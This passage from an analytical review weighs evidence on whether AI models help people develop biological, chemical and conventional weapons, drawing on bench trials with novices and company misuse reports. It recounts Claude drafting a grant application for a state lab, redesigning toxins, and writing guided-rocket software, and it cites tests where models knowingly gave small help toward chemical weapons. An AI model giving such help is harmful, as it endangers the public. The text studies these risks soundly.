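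In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The estimate treats very different tasks as examples of one kind of work, so it is a rough guide to the size of the benefit.

The novices who got further in eight weeks might have succeeded more often in sixteen, or they might all have got stuck at the same late step. The trial was too short to tell which.

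### How people used the models

The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day and used the models more often than any single website. Both groups still named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the AI group ranked it above each individual model. Hong and colleagues suggest that videos may convey some physical techniques better than written answers. The comparison slightly favors YouTube, because participants divided their AI use among models from three companies but had no close alternative to YouTube for video.

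Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group increasingly believed that models would have helped them. The two groups reported similar frustration and effort, so the AI group's disappointment probably came from its experience with the models rather than from finding the laboratory work harder.

Some participants may not have known how to get the most from the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph can include details a novice would not think to describe. However, people who used the models more did not clearly do better at the cell task. By contrast, UK AISI reports that in its own unpublished bench studies, novices succeeded at hard tasks with a model, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates and no comparison with people who had only the internet.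 Neither finding shows whether asking more questions helps, because participants chose how much to ask. Keen people may ask more and also work harder, while others may ask more because they are failing.

### The reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND

Assembling DNA was the only task on which the AI group did worse than the internet group. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set and decide how to join them, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group asked for materials, and 56 of them asked for the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so it looked as if most people had known what to do but lacked the manual skill.

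In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that many of the 56 had asked for the right pieces along with several wrong ones, and had then used a wrong combination. The table shows the outcome for all 77 people in the AI group, based on the last approach each tried.

| Outcome in the AI group | People |
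|---|---|
| Never asked for materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces or the wrong method | 31 |
| Used a workable approach but failed at the bench | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people therefore had a real chance of success at the bench, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. On the original count, the figure would have been 12 of 56, or 21 per cent. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41 per cent as an upper limit, because those who chose an unworkable approach might have failed at the bench even with a workable one. The people who chose correctly may have been more careful in general. If all 60 who asked for materials had chosen a workable approach and done as well as the 29, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12.

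The models were at least partly responsible for this. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and suggested the wrong supplies, and the reanalysis confirms that bad advice was frequent. Participants may also have left out information that the models needed. Either way, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects novices to miss these errors, and many participants evidently did.

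In this task, more people failed because of a digital step than because of the physical work that followed it. This complicates a popular summary of the evidence. Chan and colleagues compare the bench trial with the computer-based study of novices and suggest that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They conclude that a new trial might find more uplift. That conclusion fits SecureBio's earlier argument, which Mak helped write, that tacit knowledge is an overrated barrier. The counts are harder to dismiss because they come from what participants wrote in their notebooks at the time.

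Another test suggests that models cannot yet plan such work reliably, despite the better answers to one set of questions. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), published in October, models must write complete plans for assembling DNA. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6 per cent overall. Even with ten attempts at each task, it failed to produce a usable plan for 14 of 50. Many of its failed plans were nearly right, with errors that an experienced biologist would have caught in a routine check. A novice would be less likely to catch these errors, or to recognise which of ten plans was usable. The test's tasks may be harder than those in the trial, so the two results are compatible.

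### Hands or models?

There are two proposed explanations for why AI added so little in the trial. One is that novices lacked manual skill and judgement, which a model cannot supply in words. *A New Study Taking Responsible Innovation From Benchmarks to Benchwork*, a newsletter article from the Connected Ideas Project, takes this view and attributes YouTube's popularity to biology being "embodied". The other explanation is that the models of 2025 gave too much bad advice, and that better ones would have produced more successes.

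The recount supports both explanations, with somewhat more weight on the models. Of the people who started assembling DNA and failed, 31 had a plan that could not work and 17 had a workable plan. Better models could have helped the first group directly. They might have helped the second group only if they could work out from a description or a photograph what had gone wrong. Many people also succeeded at the cell task, which counts against the idea that manual skill is always out of a beginner's reach.

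However, the recount covers only one of the five tasks. Success rates were just as low for making the virus and measuring genetic material, but there is no similar count of whether people failed at those tasks because of bad plans or clumsy work. The published numbers also cover only the AI group, so they do not show whether people with the internet alone planned better. The 17 people who never asked for materials fit neither explanation well. They may have run out of time, lost interest or never understood the task.

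Repeating the trial with newer models could distinguish between the two explanations. If poor manual skill was the main problem, more people should start assembling DNA with a workable plan but still fail at the bench about as often as before.

### Trials in 2026

Active Site has been running such a repeat, but no results had appeared by early December 2026. It recruited novices through job advertisements titled *Research Protocol Technician*, one for an eight-week round from late June to late August and another for a round from late September to 20 November. Participants work individually, "with or without an AI", alongside about 40 others. If 40 is the size of a whole round rather than one shift, each round will have even less statistical power than the 2025 trial, though the researchers could combine the rounds. MATS's *Active Site*, a page for applicants to a research fellowship, says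 data from a "new 2026 novice uplift study" will include conversations with the models and weekly notebook entries.

The forecasters did not expect a big change. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7 per cent of an AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11 per cent in 2030. They predicted this before the reanalysis showed how many people had followed a bad plan, so some might now give higher numbers. Reflection AI said in November that it was in the early stages of bench trials for its more capable models.

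The delay is partly due to the method. Righetti, who helped to lead the 2025 trial, writes for METR that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial took four people more than a year, while companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of creating a major biology benchmark. Righetti considers the shortage of people who can run such studies a bigger obstacle than money.

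Righetti proposes running a large trial about every six months and using it to check the quicker written tests that companies apply to each new model. If a trial showed more uplift than expected, a company could tighten its safeguards. This would not work for open-weight models, because a company cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded. He therefore wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them.

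### Teams, experts and secrecy

No published trial has tested teams in the laboratory. Participants at Los Alamos and in the Active Site trial worked separately so that they could not copy one another, which was the right way to measure what one person can do. But Aum Shinrikyo, the Soviet institutes and Iraq's programmes all relied on groups. Colleagues might catch one another's mistakes and a model's, which would raise success rates with or without AI. A model might also help a group of beginners less than it helps one beginner, because the group can already divide up the reading. Romero-Severson and colleagues call for studies of groups without predicting the result.

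A second gap is the lack of evidence on trained people, which matters if Moulange is right that AI helps people with intermediate skills most. A biologist would be more likely than a novice to notice that a plan could not work, and so might benefit from models that misled the participants in 2025. But experts are harder to recruit and differ more from one another. Righetti adds that success is harder to define when the work is new. Active Site has taken a step towards studying trained people. Its advertisement for a *Synthetic Biology Associate* asked for students or recent graduates with laboratory experience to assemble genes with the help of AI. The post ran for 16 weeks from the end of March 2026, at 25 hours a week, and further posts of 12 and 16 weeks were due to end in December. The advertisements mention no comparison group, so this work may not measure uplift.

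Those 16 weeks come to 400 hours, more than twice the length of the 2025 trial but far less than the years that state programmes needed. The 2025 trial was easier than a real project in some respects. The researchers supplied the parts for each task, so someone who failed to assemble the DNA could still try to make the virus. In a real project, one failure would stop the next stage, and early errors could cause trouble later. Participants also did not have to choose a project or obtain supplies, and the virus they made was simpler to produce than influenza.

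In other respects the trial was harder than a real attempt. Participants could not study at home, post questions on a forum or pay someone for advice, and they had to stop after eight weeks even if they were close to success. They worked for an hourly wage and a bonus, while someone who wanted a weapon might be more persistent. Later users will also have more practice with AI, and third parties may build better tools on top of the models. The trial's restrictions applied to both groups, so they probably lowered success rates overall, but nobody knows whether they made the difference between the groups larger or smaller.

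No public bench trial has tested AI help with chemistry, although Active Site has suggested chemical synthesis as a subject for future work. A trained chemist may get more out of written instructions than a biologist does, so the biology results are a poor guide to what such a trial would find.

Secrecy and recruitment are the hardest conditions to reproduce. Everyone in these trials worked openly, in a well-equipped building, with safety staff nearby. They had no reason to stop work when a police car passed, as Aum's members did, and did not have to decide whom to trust. The trials therefore do not test whether AI lets a group manage with fewer specialists. Researchers could test part of that claim with harmless work by letting teams with and without a model pay for hours with a human expert and comparing how many hours each team bought, but they could not test whether people hiding a crime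 would risk asking an expert for help.

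## Reports of use: scientists who turned to AI models

Participants in laboratory trials work openly, so the trials cannot show how people with something to hide would use a model. AI companies' records of what people ask sometimes can. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. It described the people involved as working scientists, did not assert that they intended harm, and withheld their names, institutions and countries.

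### The five cases

| Project | What the scientists wanted from Claude | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| First virus study | Help with a grant application, later editing of research write-ups | Work planned at a military research institute |
| Second virus study | Literature, study planning, data analysis, choice of experiments, editing | A credible research institution |
| Third virus study | A complete grant application | A state-associated laboratory |
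| First toxin study | A catalogue of natural toxins and a computer system to improve on them | A state-supported programme |
| Second toxin study | Computer redesign of toxins, quarterly progress reports | A national research programme |

Anthropic's filters blocked the first grant application. Claude later edited write-ups of the same research, and Anthropic inferred from them that the work had gone beyond a proposal. The second researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. That project was at a very early stage, although the group probably already had samples of the virus.

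All five projects could also have had peaceful uses. The stated aim of the first toxin study, for instance, was to find painkillers and antidepressants. Anthropic was suspicious largely because of who the users seemed to be. According to NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, the company suspected in each case that the researchers had ties to the government or military of a country it had banned, had deliberately hidden their location and identity, or both.

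### What Claude did for trained scientists

The third virus study is the clearest example of a model doing work that trained staff would normally do. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole funding application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistics and contingency plans. In many laboratories, several people would spend weeks on such a document. Anthropic does not say how good the application was or whether it won funding. Even a good application would not show that the model could write a working protocol, because an application only has to persuade reviewers. In Anthropic's trial in April, biologists wrote protocols with a newer model than most of these scientists used, and even the best protocol contained critical errors.

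Anthropic estimated that Claude gave limited uplift to the researcher in the second virus study, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The researcher had used two of Anthropic's weaker models. The estimate is the investigators' judgement, since nobody could compare the researcher's progress with what it would have been without Claude. The same is true of all five cases, so they show what scientists wanted from a model but do not measure uplift as a trial does.

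The two toxin studies come closest to supporting the claim that AI can fill a gap in a team. Computational design is a separate specialism, and a laboratory that studies toxins may not have anyone trained in it. Claude may have taken the place of a colleague from that field, unless the researchers were already computational biologists, in which case it mainly saved them time. Anthropic does not say whether they were, and it does not report that anyone made or tested the redesigned molecules.

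Claude's filters let most of the toxin work through by design, because they were meant to keep novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. Anthropic concluded that trained people working on new compounds are a different problem, because a filter cannot reliably tell a drug researcher from a weapons researcher when both ask the same technical questions. The company wants to restrict the most advanced biological help to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

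These are cases of possible expert uplift. The scientists had training and institutional support, and at least two of the projects had access to suitable laboratories or materials. None of the scientists needed Claude to teach them basic laboratory skills, so the cases provide no evidence about whether a model can make up for a lack of those skills, which the trials with novices tried to measure.

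### Engineers who did without software engineers

The same report describes six cases involving conventional weapons (three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen). In four of them, people used Claude to develop software for weapons. These users already had the relevant expertise and hardware, but they lacked programmers or preferred not to hire them.

In the Yemeni case, a group working on guided weapons used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to check the code. The group test-fired a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon. Experienced teams also have failed rocket tests, so a failed test does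 not show that Claude was a poor substitute for engineers.

Other users used Claude in place of office staff. In one Chinese case, Claude drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for a naval weapon, then criticised successive drafts as a hostile reviewer. A Russian buyer used Claude with other software to automate much of a procurement clerk's work.

The strongest examples of AI replacing staff do not involve weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that one consultant in Mali used Claude as the engineering workforce for a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. In China, a unit that investigated religious groups had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. It is unclear how many the unit produced before it shrank, or whether AI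 was the only reason it did.

These cases support the claim that AI lets a project recruit fewer people, at least for work done at a computer. They are a poor guide to how many people a biological weapons programme could do without, because a programmer can run code in a simulation and find an error within minutes, while a biologist may wait days for a result that is hard to interpret. Models are also unusually good at programming. In the five biology cases, Claude wrote, analysed and designed, but there is no sign that it replaced anyone doing laboratory work.

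The Yemeni group also did not gain the secrecy that a smaller staff is supposed to bring. It had fewer engineers who might talk, but Anthropic could examine the requests it sent to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared what it had learned with public and private partners, but by then the group had built simulation tools that did not rely on Claude. The group would have avoided this exposure if it had used an open-weight model on its own computers.

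### Were the scientists working on weapons?

Two former American officials who reviewed the report before publication were alarmed by it. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times story by Volz, quotes Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Weber argued that Russia, China and North Korea still develop such weapons, so their researchers should have no access to these models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the findings supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building harmful pathogens.

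Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether the first virus study "was meant to be weaponised", but that such research at a military institution was concerning.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thought the cases supported a much weaker conclusion. He said in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), an article by a physician and journalist, that it is impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. All the pathogens involved were current public health threats somewhere in the world, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. A military institute's involvement did not prove that there was an offensive programme either, since the American military also funds infectious disease research to protect its troops.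 To judge a case, Koblentz would want to know what the researcher had published, who paid for the work, the institution's affiliations, and whether there was other evidence that the country had an active weapons programme.

Koblentz accepted that the scientists' efforts to hide could indicate a weapons programme, but said they could equally have wanted the best tools for their research and careers. A second expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, said the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers getting round national blocks to get the help their American and European counterparts already had.

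The sceptics have the better argument on this point. If 100 biologists in a blocked country use Claude and two of them work on weapons, all 100 have to hide their location. Learning that one of them hid it therefore leaves the chance that this person works on weapons at 2%. Concealment is evidence of weapons work only when it goes beyond what access requires. In the second toxin study, the researcher told Claude to keep the identity of the toxins vague in progress reports, which isn't necessary to use a model. That is a better reason for suspicion, although a scientist might also do it to protect unpublished results or follow an official secrecy rule.

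Anthropic also compared the cases with Biopreparat, where most Soviet researchers did not know the purpose of their work. The comparison is a fair warning that an honest scientist may not know what a project is for. But it also makes the suspicion very hard to disprove, because even a sincere civilian explanation no longer counts as evidence of innocence, and only the kind of outside information Koblentz listed could settle the question.

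### The 30-day sweep

Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions". It found roughly 35 separate research efforts in biology. Most were ordinary civilian science, but an unspecified number had notable potential for misuse.

The sweep gives some idea of the background from which Anthropic chose its cases, but it would be more useful with a comparison. Universities in the United States also do research that could help with either a vaccine or a weapon, and a similar sweep of their accounts might find as large a share. Without that figure, nobody can say whether these institutions were unusual.

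*Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, a CNN story by McPhillips, describes the 35 efforts as having "potentially concerning activity" but does not mention that most were ordinary science. It also quotes the report's line that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, which comes from the section on hacking. The biology section is about trained scientists and does not include that claim.

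### What one company can see

Anthropic finds misuse through its detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. It is therefore most likely to find the behaviour its tools look for and the people its partners already suspect. Beginners whose questions it blocks at once may never appear in a case study, because the company set out to publish its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. The five cases include no novices, but this is weak evidence that novices are not attempting misuse.

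A company also sees only what people send to its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that people may use different models for different parts of an operation. The group in the first virus study also had access to another company's model. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say which model it was or whether it answered the requests Claude had refused. AI companies also cannot see what happens in the laboratory. Anthropic can read a plan for an experiment but usually cannot tell whether anyone carried it out or whether it worked.

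Anthropic's interests may also have influenced the report. The cases support its policy of restricting access by country and offering help with advanced biology only to verified users. But Anthropic disclosed uses that its filters missed and said the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat from Claude. It also had a good reason to withhold the details that outsiders would need to check its account, since naming scientists who may be innocent could endanger them. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the attempts but noted that both steps were voluntary.

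The report also contains little information about the strongest models. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, the misuse cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable or Mythos models.

### Poisons, possible novices and an armed group

Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over 100 national security specialists. Seventy per cent believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They thought the chief danger was that AI lowers the barrier for less skilled groups and states. None of Anthropic's five cases involves less skilled groups or states.

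OpenAI's threat report for June 2026, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, covers two propaganda campaigns and contains no biological or chemical case. A month later, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. The absence of such cases from a company's threat report is therefore not evidence that nobody has asked.

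The Journal's investigation comes closest to a report about novices and about chemistry. According to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), OpenAI said most of the requests concerned poisons. Biology and terrorism experts later judged some of the answers accurate, and the instructions were simple enough for a high school student. OpenAI banned the users but did not inform the authorities. It said it alerts them when it considers a danger credible, which suggests it did not think these users posed one.

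The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that autumn. Pearl's summary places the requests in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's counts them from that summer on.

Neither account shows who the users were, and some may have been curious, writing fiction or testing the model. Neither describes anyone who made a poison. An answer that a teenager could follow does not necessarily provide uplift, and Pearl suspects that reliable books remain more dangerous than chatbots. Many poisons that can kill one person are useless as weapons against large groups, so the requests are better evidence about the risk of murder than about the risk of chemical weapons.

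The other chemical evidence from 2026 comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in these tests. This doesn't show that the help would have made a difference.

The best evidence from outside the AI companies concerns Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. Antonia Juelich, a researcher with the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, held 57 interviews with 27 former members. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports her finding that both main factions used AI for planning, for help with weapons and for reviewing missions afterwards, though the weapons were conventional. The former members may have exaggerated or misremembered what happened in a group they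 had left, but unlike the AI companies, they had no AI product to promote or defend.

CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* reports that Boko Haram staffed its AI teams with trusted bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. One former fighter said, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." If he is right, a model can help people who already know a trade learn more with fewer dangerous trials. The group may also have chosen senior people because it trusted them, so the staffing does not prove that they gained more than beginners would have.

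OpenAI concluded in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that people who misused its models were adding AI to old methods to work faster, without gaining new offensive abilities. Most of the cases from 2026 fit that description. The case of the consultant in Mali fits it less well, because a large enough gain in speed lets one person do what used to take an organisation. No published case shows anyone gaining that much speed in work on a biological or chemical weapon.
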